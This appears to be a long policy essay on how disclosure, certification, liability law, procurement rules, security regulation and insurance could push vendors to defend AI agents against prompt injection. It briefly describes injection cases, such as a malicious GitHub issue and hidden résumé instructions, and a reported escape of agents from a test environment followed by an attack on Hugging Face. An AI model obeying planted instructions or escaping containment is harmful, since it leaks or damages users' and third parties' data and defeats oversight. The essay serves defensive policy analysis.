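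Vendors have reasonable excuses for not publishing some advisories. When a company fixes a service on its own servers, every customer gets the fix immediately and has nothing to install. A model's general tendency to obey injected text also doesn't fit well into a catalogue of flaws with fixed and unfixed versions. But neither excuse applies to a tool that customers have pinned to a specific version.

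Missing advisories also mislead buyers. If one vendor publishes ten flaws and another quietly repairs ten similar ones, the second looks safer. A buyer who counts advisories would choose the less honest vendor, which gives every vendor a reason not to publish flaws.

Vendors sometimes disclose security flaws in their agents. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers research from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in which a single malicious GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) could be enough for an attack. All three companies released protections, and Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE for Claude Code. So a buyer can't tell from a vendor's advisories, or lack of them, whether it is hiding flaws.

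### Would a certificate help?

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can help a market work when buyers can't judge quality. A guarantee is convincing because it costs the seller of a bad product more. Agent vendors guarantee very little, since their standard terms cap what they will pay. A well-known brand gives buyers some reassurance, but Google's very different treatment of Chrome and Antigravity shows that a company can be careful with one product and careless with another under the same brand.

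A certificate from an independent tester could do the same job if weak agents usually failed the test. In the worked example, suppose buyers will pay $8 more for a certified assistant and isolated assistants always pass. A vendor that adds isolation gets the $8 plus $2.40 in avoided losses, minus the $6 cost, for a net gain of $4.40. A vendor that doesn't gets, on average, $8 multiplied by its chance of passing. Isolation is therefore more profitable as long as assistants without it pass less than 55% of the time, so even quite a crude test can work.

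Buyers can't rely on a certification test if vendors can retake it in secret. An undefended assistant with a 30% chance of passing each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three, so cheating is more profitable than isolation, ignoring testing fees. Certificates should therefore record both failed and successful attempts.

The tester's incentives matter too. Anderson complained in 2001 that vendors who pay for their own security evaluations look for the most lenient evaluator. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites displaying the best-known seal of trustworthiness were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because the certifier checked very little and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Buyers or insurers who required a certificate but accepted one from any tester would give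 vendors more reason to choose a lenient tester.

A useful certificate for agents would have to cover the finished product, with its actual tools and default settings, and the testers would have to adapt their attacks to that product. The certificate would also have to expire quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, and by the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had already changed Codex's reviewer.

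## How would liability change vendors' choices?

Better tests help buyers protect themselves, but they do little for the friend whose illness leaks from somebody else's mailbox. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, could help her because it can make the vendor pay even when the victim isn't a customer. It could also lead the vendor to add isolation. In the earlier worked example, the vendor leaves isolation out if it bears 15% of the harm but adds it if it bears more than 37.5%. If a new rule raised its share to 50%, isolation would cost the vendor $6 per user and save it $8.

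Damages alone may not raise the vendor's share that far. In the earlier example of a consumer who loses $5,000, only one victim in 40 notices the loss, traces it to the agent and pursues it. Even without a cap, those claims add only 2.5 percentage points to the vendor's share, which has to rise by 22.5 points. Courts would have to award nine times the actual loss, or the law would have to make losses much easier to trace and claim.

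### Negligence, strict liability and contracts

Under negligence, a vendor pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. Isolation in the example costs society $7, including the usefulness that users lose, and prevents $16 of harm. A court that knew these figures would find the vendor negligent for leaving it out. The vendor could avoid liability for all $20 of expected harm by spending $6 on isolation.

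Under strict liability, a vendor pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. It would expect to pay $20 per user without isolation and $4 with it, so it would again choose isolation. The court does not have to decide whether isolation was worth its cost, which is a great advantage when experts disagree about how many tasks isolation makes an agent fail. But the court still has to decide what caused the loss and how large it was.

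The two rules differ in who pays for the remaining $4 of harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence can make people careful about a risky activity while still letting them do too much of it. Suppose a customer values an isolated assistant at $3 more than its price. Under negligence, a careful vendor pays nothing for the remaining harm, so the customer buys the assistant and society is a dollar worse off. Under strict liability, the vendor adds the $4 to the price and the customer doesn't buy it.

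The vendor and the buyer can also decide by contract who pays. If both understood the risk, they could often reach a sensible bargain, since isolation would save the buyer $8 and leave the vendor only $3.60 worse off. But buyers usually can't tell whether they are getting isolation, most have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and the friend has no part in the bargain.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

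Law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" bear the loss. This is the party best able to compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it and then act, and it may not be the party most people would blame.

The vendor, the deployer and the user of the inbox assistant can each prevent some of the harm. The table lists one precaution for each, with invented figures per user per year.

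| Party | Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented without isolation | Harm prevented after isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Isolating strangers' emails | $7.00 | $16.00 | n/a |
| Deployer | Keeping the assistant away from payroll and client files | $0.80 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| User | Reading every confirmation prompt closely | $30.00 | $8.00 | $1.60 |

The best combination is isolation by the vendor and access limits set by the deployer, which together cost $7.80 and prevent $17 of harm. Reading every prompt closely is a waste of time in either case. The user is the cheapest cost avoider for only a few decisions, such as judging whether the accountant really changed banks.

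No single party should bear the whole loss. If the vendor paid for all the harm, the deployer would have no reason to spend 80 cents to prevent a dollar of it. If the deployer paid for all the harm, it would limit the agent's access but could not add isolation to the vendor's product. Shavell's analysis suggests making the vendor strictly liable but reducing the award if the claimant was careless. The vendor could also offer a discount to customers that limit access.

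The effect of liability also depends on which victims the vendor has to compensate. If buyers already pay extra to avoid a quarter of their own harm, making the vendor liable for a dollar of that harm adds only 75 cents to its incentive to prevent it. A dollar of liability for harm to third parties adds the full dollar, because nobody was paying the vendor to prevent that harm.

### Europe's new product liability law

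The European Union is about to apply strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Both the developer of an AI system and a firm that sells someone else's product under its own name count as manufacturers. The Directive would cover an inbox assistant that a start-up builds on a rented model, even if the start-up gave it away to attract customers.

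A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Several details matter for prompt injection:

- A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.
- A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Manufacturers remain liable for missing security updates while they control the software.
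- No contract can cap or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

If a claim succeeds, the last rule overrides the caps of a few hundred dollars in vendors' consumer terms.

The hardest question is whether an agent is defective if it sometimes follows instructions planted by an attacker. A vendor could argue that no one can expect perfect security when developers themselves say prompt injection may never be completely solved. But the Directive refers to what the public at large may expect, and few people who connect an agent to their mailbox have read a system card. Courts will have to decide how well an agent must resist attacks to meet that standard.

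A claimant could not prove an agent defective just by showing that it lacks a defense such as CaMeL, because the existence of a better product does not prove that another is defective. The case would be much stronger if the vendor had not fixed a known weakness even though the fix would do almost no harm to the product, as when Google declined to filter invisible characters from Gemini. The Directive also exempts vendors from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That exemption should rarely help with prompt injection, which researchers have described since 2022.

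The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the vendor does not comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely, without requiring her to explain how the model works. The vendor may try to rebut these presumptions.

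Disclosure could help the consumer who suspects her assistant but has no record of what it read. If disclosure let victims trace half of the losses they notice, instead of a fifth, the vendor's expected damages with no cap would rise from 2.5% of the harm to 6.25%. They would still be low, because half of the victims never notice the loss and most of the others do not sue.

### The losses Europe leaves out

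The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes privacy violations and purely financial losses. It therefore does not cover most of the harm that an inbox assistant is likely to do.

| What the injected assistant does | Covered? |
|---|---|
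| Deletes the employee's only copies of her family photos | Yes |
| Leaks a message, after which the friend develops a medically certified depression | Arguably |
| Leaks the same message and embarrasses the friend | No |
| Sends the employee's savings to a thief | Probably not |
| Deletes the consulting firm's client files | No |
| Leaks the draft contract and costs the client a deal | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a guide to the Directive for companies that sell agents, also concludes that the Directive does not cover lost money. The friend's depression is a hard case because the Directive counts psychological injury as damage, but not a privacy violation alone.

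So the Directive may have little effect on the worked decision. If the vendor pays in full for every covered loss and still bears 15% of the rest, its total share reaches 37.5% only when at least 26% of the harm is of a kind the Directive covers. If victims recover just half of their covered losses, that threshold rises to 64%. A coding agent that can wipe a hobbyist's computer might meet the lower threshold, but an assistant whose main danger is leaking mail probably would not.

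Other European laws fill some of the gaps. The friend can still seek compensation under data protection law, though mainly from the consulting firm. The firm might then choose a safer product or demand better terms, so the vendor could still face some pressure.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made claims easier to prove under national fault-based law, which can cover more kinds of harm. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed gaps in the rules with the Socialist member Brando Benifei, including how hard it is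 to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI product.

### Which countries are ready?

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that day. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the start as "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a later correction made it one day earlier.

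In late summer, the law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules apply to apps and AI systems from December 9 and let consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

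These delays matter because a directive binds governments, so a victim generally cannot use it against a private company until national law puts it into effect. Victims in countries that are late will have to rely on older rules, which courts may be able to interpret in line with the Directive's purpose.

National laws will also differ a little. Finland does not let manufacturers escape liability by proving that a defect was undiscoverable, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether easing access to the presumptions is lawful, since the Directive is supposed to set the same level of protection everywhere.

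Agents already on the market remain under the old rules unless the vendor changes them substantially. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update may bring an older product under the new law. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a change counts as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Giving an assistant the power to make payments might qualify, but a routine improvement to the model probably would not.

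### Suing a vendor in the United States

American victims face several obstacles, starting with the liability caps and disclaimers in vendors' contracts. People who never signed a contract can try to sue for negligence or under product liability law, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In many states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. If a victim proposed the CaMeL defense, the vendor could answer that it more than halved the number of harmless tasks that some agents completed. The victim would do better to propose a defense that interferes less with harmless tasks, such as a check on outgoing data.

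The economic loss rule is often a bigger obstacle. It generally bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, leaving people to protect themselves by contract. The rule is sensible because one error can cause financial losses to a long chain of businesses. But the client who loses a deal through the consulting firm's assistant has lost only money and has no contract with the vendor. The client may have a claim against the firm, but in many states it would have none against the vendor. Exceptions to the rule vary by state.

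The victim must also prove causation, which usually means showing it is more likely than not that the assistant obeyed planted text and that the missing defense would have stopped the attack. Suppose a vendor omitted a classifier that would have stopped 40% of such attacks. No individual victim could show that the classifier would probably have protected her, so the vendor might owe nothing, although the omission caused 40% of the losses. If the classifier would have stopped 60%, the vendor might have to pay every victim. This rule gives vendors too little reason to add several modest defenses, even if together they would stop most attacks.

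Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming the AI itself, whether they built, changed or merely used the system, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Victims must still prove their case, and vendors can still dispute causation or argue that the victim was careless. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would treat AI systems as products, which would settle one of the questions that now divide courts.

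### Cases about safeguards

Several current cases could affect what vendors have to build, though none is about prompt injection. PYMNTS, summarizing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes three. In a case against the software company Workday, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable along with its customers. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on the theory that a company can be liable for a defective design or inadequate safeguards. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts, because the users had given permission but Amazon had not. The case had reached an appeals court by June.

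California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is the most ambitious. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No outsider had planted instructions for the agents. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that the agents had escaped, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

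Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the law on unfair business practices. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

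A victory for California could still help victims of prompt injection. If a known danger creates a duty to build safeguards, vendors will struggle to call injection unforeseeable, because they have published warnings about it for years. But the cases differ because OpenAI controlled the whole test, while harm from an injected assistant results from the combined decisions of a vendor, a deployer, a user and a criminal. A settlement would leave the legal question open.

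Making a vendor give up the profit it gained by omitting a defense could be especially useful when nobody can measure the harm. In the worked example, the vendor gains $3.60 per user by leaving isolation out. A court could take that gain away without knowing how many mailboxes leaked. But the threat is weak if the vendor expects only a one-in-ten chance of losing such a case. The average penalty would then be 36 cents per user, so leaving isolation out would still be profitable.

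The law can also reward caution. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, suggests that AI regulation could help deployers by setting a standard of care. A company that met the standard could argue that it had done its duty even if an attack succeeded. Companies would have a clearer target than if a court decided afterward what was reasonable, but a weak or outdated standard would protect companies that should have done more.

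### What happened when banks had to pay

Payment fraud offers some historical evidence of what happens when losses move to the companies that design a system. Since 1979, Regulation E in the United States has limited a consumer's loss to $50 if she promptly reports a stolen bank card. Banks have to cover most of the remaining loss from unauthorized transfers, and they invested in detecting fraud. Anderson's comparison with Britain, Norway and the Netherlands suggests that the rule made American banks spend more effectively. Cash machines were still spreading when it began, however, so a simple before-and-after comparison is difficult.

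Business accounts follow a rule closer to negligence. A business may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank used commercially reasonable security. In the 2012 case *Patco*, a bank asked security questions for every transfer above $1, which gave criminals who recorded customers' typing more chances to steal the answers. An appeals court found the bank's security inadequate. In *Choice Escrow* (2014), a customer had refused a system that required two people to approve each transfer, and it bore the loss when thieves took $440,000.

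An agent vendor might cite *Choice Escrow* if a business turned off an optional defense. That argument would be reasonable if the business understood the risk and could have done its work with the defense on. It would be weaker if the defense disabled the agent, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does for personal accounts. A customer's decision to refuse the defense also should not bind the people whose messages are in its mailbox.

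Pressure on banks did not always produce good security. After American regulators asked for stronger authentication in 2005, many banks adopted SiteKey, which showed customers a familiar picture before they entered their passwords. A missing picture meant the site might be fake. Within about a year, researchers showed how to get around SiteKey, and user studies found that customers ignored a missing picture. The system looked like security but relied on customers to be attentive. Banks later moved toward checks that customers hardly notice, such as recognizing a familiar device.

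Britain went further on October 7, 2024, when it began requiring banks and payment firms to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which also gives the receiving firm a reason to close criminals' accounts. Banks can refuse to reimburse a grossly negligent customer, unless the customer was vulnerable.

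The early results are mixed. The trade body UK Finance counted a fifth fewer cases of this fraud in 2024, but the new rule covered less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by a further 8% from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% because the average case was larger, mainly due to investment scams. Criminals and banks were changing their methods anyway, so these figures do not isolate the rule's effect. But they are evidence against the fear that guaranteed refunds would quickly make customers reckless, because reckless customers should have produced more cases.

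Reimbursement rules can also inconvenience honest customers. Britain let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which can stop a theft but can also delay a legitimate house purchase. The fraud totals do not show how often each outcome occurred.

Agents could weaken some of these protections. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reports. Regulation E may support the bank, because its definition of an unauthorized transfer generally excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers software that follows instructions in a stranger's email. American Express, by contrast, committed in April 2026 to covering certain agent purchases. A card company can see the amount, seller and time of each purchase, so it can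 price this risk far more easily than a vendor can price the risk of a leaked mailbox.

### Could liability do more harm than good?

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay the damages. If a start-up has $2 million and one attack does $20 million of harm to its customers, it can lose at most a tenth of the harm, well below the 37.5% it would need to bear. Shavell called this the "judgment-proof" problem. Such a company may also take more risks than a rich rival, because bankruptcy limits its losses but not its gains.

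Under the European Directive, a victim may be able to claim compensation from the model provider instead of the start-up if the model was a defective component. The provider would then have a reason to check what its customers build. But it can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the start-up's design, which would usually be the case if the product lacked isolation. The Directive also lets countries set up funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers. A fund would compensate victims without making the start-up more careful. Insurance could make it more careful, but only if the insurer charged careless companies more.

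Liability can also make vendors too cautious. In the worked example, a vendor that paid for all the harm would add isolation once it prevented $6 of harm per user, although society gains only when it prevents more than $7. The gap is small because the vendor loses $4 of revenue when annoyed customers leave. If customers were locked in and the vendor lost only $1, it would add isolation once it prevented $3 of harm, and users would lose useful features to prevent fairly minor losses. Strict liability is therefore most likely to produce excessive caution where customers have little choice, and awards of several times the actual loss would make this worse. A negligence court could avoid the problem by counting the lost usefulness, but it may not have enough information to do so.

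The European Parliament and Council exempted free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Without this exemption, open-source developers could be especially vulnerable, since they charge nothing and can't raise prices to cover lawsuits. If a vendor builds such software into its agent, the vendor, not the volunteer, is liable for the defects. This seems right, because the vendor earns the revenue and decides what the agent can access. The exemption does not cover a company that supplies open-source software for money, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

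A small commercial developer gets less protection. A larger manufacturer can agree not to try to recover damages from the developer, but the agreement does not prevent a victim from suing the developer directly.

The most serious objection is that vendors might respond to liability by collecting more approvals. If a new rule raises the vendor's share to 40%, isolation costs the vendor $6 and cuts its expected loss from $8.00 to $1.60, for a gain of 40 cents. But suppose courts also halve the award whenever the user approved the harmful action. Confirmation prompts that stop only 10% of attacks would then cut the vendor's expected loss from $8.00 to $3.60. If the prompts cost the vendor $1 in lost revenue, it gains $3.40. Adding isolation would save it only another $2.88, less than the $6 cost, so the vendor leaves isolation out. The prompts prevent $2 in expected losses but waste $3 of each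 user's time.

European law partly guards against this by requiring manufacturers to account for reasonably foreseeable behavior, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A vendor could hardly call careless approval unforeseeable after Anthropic's paid testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Hengesbaugh also warns deployers that a defense that depends on human approval may be unworkable, because an attack through an agent can move faster than people can react. But the Directive also lets courts reduce an award if the victim was at fault, and they have yet to decide whether clicking "approve" counts as fault.

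Courts could limit the damage by treating a user's approval as fault only when the prompt made the danger clear. Someone who approved the innocent-looking report in Hossain and colleagues' example was not careless, but someone who sent a large payment after a specific warning about the recipient might have been. Under Britain's rule, even that person would lose the refund only if they had been grossly careless.

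## What could procurement rules, security law and insurance add?

Liability law doesn't help a victim who never learns that her mail leaked, and prompt injection may leave many people in that position. Buyers, regulators and insurers can act before any victim comes forward. A buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor adds a defense, a regulator can fine a vendor for selling an insecure product, and an insurer can charge customers more for using such a product.

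### What a large buyer can do

Testing an assistant properly is expensive, but a large buyer can spread the cost. If a test costs $200,000, the consulting firm with 200 employees would pay $1,000 for each of them. A government department with 100,000 staff would pay $2 for each. (These figures are invented, like those in the earlier worked example.)

The department can also remove the vendor's main reason for leaving out isolation. In the worked example, isolation cost the vendor $2 per user to run and $4 in lost revenue. If the department commits to buying 100,000 licenses with isolation, the vendor loses no revenue on them, so it pays $2 per user and avoids $2.40 in losses. The department avoids $8 of harm per user, loses $5 of usefulness and pays $2 for the test, so it gains $1. The people whose messages are in the mailboxes gain $5.60, even if they don't notice the change.

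An even larger purchase would spread the engineering costs over more licenses. The $5 million of engineering work assumed earlier, spread over five years, adds $10 a year to each of the 100,000 licenses, and the purchase no longer makes sense. With a million licenses, it adds $1 a year, and the vendor would lose 60 cents per user, which the buyers could easily add to the price.

Other customers may benefit later, as they did when OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode from large organizations to personal accounts. But a vendor can instead build a separate edition for the government and leave its ordinary product unchanged.

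### What governments require

The US government has started to use its buying power. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, issued a clause for AI purchases that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated tests of a model's safety and suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report any change that materially weakens its guardrails. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause explicitly covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting terms of service. Vendors must also report material violations within 72 hours.

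These duties are general, and an assistant could meet them all without isolation. But the right to run tests could become important, because GSA could plant instructions in a test mailbox and suspend an assistant that obeyed them. The seven-day rule could also discourage vendors from quietly weakening a default, since a vendor whose assistant stopped asking permission before sending email would presumably have to tell the government. It would be harder to decide whether replacing the permission request with a classifier, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, weakens the guardrails.

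Even the US government has to bargain with vendors. The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to contracts for AI in general. The June draft reached every company in a model's supply chain, including some with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, though Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, emphasizes their complaints about open-source AI and "unbiased AI principles", not about security. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that GSA made some of the changes industry groups had requested.

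The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". This limit is reasonable for privacy but leaves a gap for prompt injection. A firm that trains a model for others to run on their own servers never handles the government's data, so the clause gives it no duties, even though its training affects how well the agent resists planted instructions. The main contractor remains responsible but can't easily retrain the model. GSA may yet close the gap, since it issued the clause as a temporary deviation from its regulations and still plans a formal rulemaking.

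Among other public rules and guidance, only voluntary documents mention prompt injection. The binding ones cover general security or other subjects.

| Document | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Guardrails and data handling in general | Yes, for vendors whose contracts include it |
| White House budget office memo M-25-22 (2025) | Mainly competition, data rights and performance | Yes, but for agencies, not vendors |
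| FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for US agencies | General cloud security | Yes, for most cloud services that agencies use |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency | Many risks, including prompt injection | No |
| Britain's code of practice for AI cyber security (2025) | AI security, including indirect prompt injection | No |
| EU model clauses for public purchases of AI (2025) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in general | Only if a buyer puts them in a contract |

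General rules are still useful because they can require a vendor to encrypt data, control access and keep logs, all of which limit the damage from an attack. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for the new problems that agents create. For example, an assistant running on well-protected servers could still email the salary list to a stranger.

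More specific American guidance may follow. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and it named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks. Any public buyer can make voluntary guidance binding without new laws by writing it into a contract.

### What companies demand

Companies have slowed their adoption of AI, but it is rarely clear that prompt injection was the reason. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being, partly because of indirect prompt injection. This advice does not show how many companies blocked them.

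*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed implementation because of possible errors and malfunctions, and a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A vendor with a demonstrably safer agent might therefore win over some hesitant customers. But errors and malfunctions include far more than injection, and executives who delay a project may never have asked the vendor for a better defense.

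Vendors treat business customers more cautiously. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode opt-in for enterprise customers. This suggests that vendors expect large customers to object to unwelcome changes, but a case where a customer's demand changed a default would be stronger evidence of their influence. Such caution also does little for people who use an agent at home.

### Europe's security laws

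The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whoever buys them. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also limit the damage an attack can do and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

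The Act does not mention prompt injection, but it defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include it. Regulators are more likely to judge each product against the risk assessment the Act requires than to apply its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities literally. A literal reading might stop anyone from selling an agent that reads email, since every vendor knows some planted instructions will work. Under a risk-based reading, Google would find it very hard to defend Antigravity's default list, which approved a site where anyone could collect stolen data. An inbox assistant without isolation might be acceptable if the vendor could show that attacks rarely succeed. The Act is therefore more likely to remove careless defaults than to force vendors to give up useful features.

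The reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users, which should help developers who have pinned a vulnerable version of a coding agent. But a researcher's demonstration does not trigger a report, because exploitation has to involve a malicious actor. A theft that the manufacturer never hears about does not trigger one either.

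The Act also leaves out some agents. It covers apps, browsers and browser extensions, along with any remote processing by the vendor that they need to work. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website. In Europe, the Act would probably cover OpenAI's Atlas browser but might not cover the ChatGPT website.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to describing prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behavior by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, so it would have to resist a résumé containing hidden instructions to rank the applicant first. The consulting firm's inbox assistant usually would not count, even though a leak from it could do more harm than a bad ranking.

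These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2, 2027, a vendor that sells an easily fooled hiring agent cannot be fined under Article 15.

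### How insurance could reward a defense

Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charge an employer less when its assistant isolates emails from strangers, the employer has a reason to pay for isolation even though it will never see the defense stop an attack.

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for pricing insurance for agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

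Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry it works in. The last one adds a charge because many customers could suffer losses at once.

In the worked example, attacks cost the buyer an average of $10 per user per year without isolation and $2 with it. If the insurer covers this loss, keeps a 20% margin and makes no other adjustments, it should charge $12.50 without isolation and $2.50 with it. Isolation would then save the buyer $10 in premiums, easily enough to persuade the vendor, which adds isolation once buyers will pay $3.60 more for it.

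Real discounts tend to be smaller. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, while nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%. In this example, a 25% discount is worth $3.13, slightly too little to change the vendor's decision, but a 40% discount is worth $5, which is enough. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should give larger discounts for designs such as CaMeL than for filters that a creative attacker can get around.

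Insurance could make things worse if every employer pays the same premium, because an insured employer then saves nothing by choosing isolation and will prefer the more convenient assistant. Most coverage of agents today has this problem. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that don't mention AI but may have to pay for its mistakes. The insurers haven't priced the risk, so careful customers don't get lower premiums.

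Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and several large ones have filed exclusions of their own. An employer with such a policy bears the loss itself, so it has more reason to ask about defenses. But this is a blunt way to restore the incentive, because the client whose contract leaked may recover nothing if the employer can't afford to pay. Some specialist insurers now sell explicit AI coverage with limits of up to $50 million, though Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive and often narrow.

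An insurer can also make a defense a condition of coverage. Cyber insurers eventually did this with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think that competition for customers kept insurers from requiring it sooner, and that earlier pressure would have reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021. Similarly, if insurers refused to cover email agents without isolation, vendors would struggle to sell those agents to companies that need insurance.

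Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. American insurers and anesthesiologists pooled data on malpractice claims from around the 1970s and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although medical technology also improved.

The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured businesses' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% for the whole economy. But insurers choose their customers, so the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurance makes firms more secure. It can even encourage crime, for instance if a gang demands a larger ransom from a company it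 knows is insured.

### Why agents are hard to insure

An insurer cannot set the right discount for a defense unless it knows how much the defense reduces losses, and it will learn this slowly from claims. At the worked example's rate of one victim in 1,000 users, an insurer that covers 1,000 users has a 37% chance of seeing no attacks in a year. Isolation raises that chance to 82%. A year without claims is therefore weak evidence of how safe the assistant is.

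The insurer could wait for more data, but the product would have changed by then. Many losses also go unnoticed, and Trout and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely include the cost. They suggest estimating the probability of a loss from tests of the customer's own agent, and its size from similar incidents that did not involve AI. A leaked client list, for example, costs about the same whether an employee or an agent leaked it.

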